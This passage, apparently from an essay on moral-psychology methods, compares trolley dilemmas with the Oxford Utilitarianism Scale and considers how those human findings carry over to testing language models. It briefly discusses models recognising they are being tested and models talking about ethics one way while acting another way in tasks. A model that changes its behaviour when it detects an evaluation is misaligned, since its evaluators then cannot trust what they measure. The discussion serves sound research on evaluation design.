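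An ordinary set of trolley problems would use only the dilemmas in the second row, so both people would appear to be 60% utilitarian. Person A, however, dislikes harming people but will do it when the benefit is large, while Person B accepts harm half the time even when it achieves almost nothing.

The method can also reveal motives that neither score was designed to measure. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (Conway, Dawtry and colleagues, 2024) varied the character of the person to be sacrificed in four studies with 1,116 participants. People were less reluctant to harm someone guilty than someone innocent, but their concern for outcomes stayed about the same. A standard trolley problem would not show this difference because it doesn't include the victim's past.

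In 2024, the Greatest Good Benchmark tested 15 language models with the Oxford scale. Most favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, a combination that matched neither an established moral theory nor ordinary people's answers. All the models are now old, but the result shows how two tests can label the same model differently. A model with these attitudes would refuse to push the man off the footbridge, so a trolley test would classify it as deontological, even though it agrees with utilitarians about how much strangers matter.

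The distinction also matters for everyday requests. When a manager asks for a misleading reference letter, an assistant with impartial beneficence would give the interests of the new employer and the other applicants as much weight as the manager's. An assistant could be very willing to push the man off the footbridge and still ignore the employer and applicants because they aren't giving it instructions.

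Agreement with a general statement is also limited evidence, because a model loses nothing by agreeing that one should give up a leg for a stranger. Most people who fill in the scale never make that sacrifice either, but researchers can compare their answers with how much they give to charity. For a model, the closest comparison would be how it treats people outside the conversation when the user would rather it ignored their interests.

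### From people to models

Only some of the objections to trolley problems depend on human psychology. These experiments tested only people, so the comparisons with models that follow are inferences.

We have no good reason to assume that the footbridge case amuses or distresses a model as it does a student. This weakens the worry about laughter, although models have learned from many jokes about trolleys and may imitate their tone. It also means we can't assume distress explains why a model answers the switch and footbridge cases differently. If people refuse to push the man because the idea upsets them, a model that refuses may only be reproducing what upset people wrote. GPT-4o's willingness to throw the switch but not push the man is therefore weak evidence that it has both a deliberate process and an emotional one.

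The link between reasoning and utilitarian answers is similarly uncertain. In the mouse experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to approve of sacrifice in hypothetical dilemmas, but no more likely to press the button. Dickinson found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more often consistently utilitarian when real money was at stake, but less often in the earlier hypothetical cases. Researchers who expect reasoning models to become more utilitarian because reflective people are more utilitarian are relying on a pattern that changes with the task.

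Trolley dilemmas lack mundane realism for models much as they do for people, since an assistant that drafts letters is no more likely than a student to face such a choice.

Familiarity with the standard cases is probably a bigger problem for models than for people. When Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology students, 64% recognised the switch case and 39% the footbridge case. Among the most active workers on an online survey platform, 85% knew the switch case. A large language model's training data almost certainly includes both cases many times, along with philosophers' arguments and survey results, so the model could reproduce the popular verdict from memory. Writing new scenarios with the same trade-off reduces this risk, which is another reason to follow the advice of Bauman and colleagues.

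A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if the scenario is new. Strong clues include having only two options, certain deaths and no way to ask a question. Researchers could ask the model whether it thinks the situation is real and discard the cases where it doesn't. But this check may be unreliable, because in the studies of people, disbelief affected the choices even of participants who had passed a similar one.

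The difference between hypothetical and real choices is harder to apply to AI models. A student can see and hear a real mouse, but a text-based model receives a description of an email tool and a working one in much the same form, so the gap between what it says and what it does might be smaller than a person's. The gap might also be larger if the model has learned to discuss ethics in one way and complete tasks in another. The human results can't settle this, because even people's choices differed from their hypothetical answers in opposite directions for shocks and meals.

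The repeated shocks suggest also testing whether a model's choices depend on what happened earlier. People's second choice took account of who had already suffered, but a model that gets each dilemma in a new conversation has no earlier events to consider. An agent working through a manager's requests might, for example, be asked to leave something out of one letter after it has already agreed to do the same in another.

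Finally, differences between models are much harder to study than differences between people. The mouse experiment had 192 participants and could still have missed a weak link between words and actions. A researcher who compares 20 models has far fewer cases, and models from the same company may resemble each other closely. Asking each model the same question a thousand times would measure its tendencies more precisely but would not increase the number of models compared.
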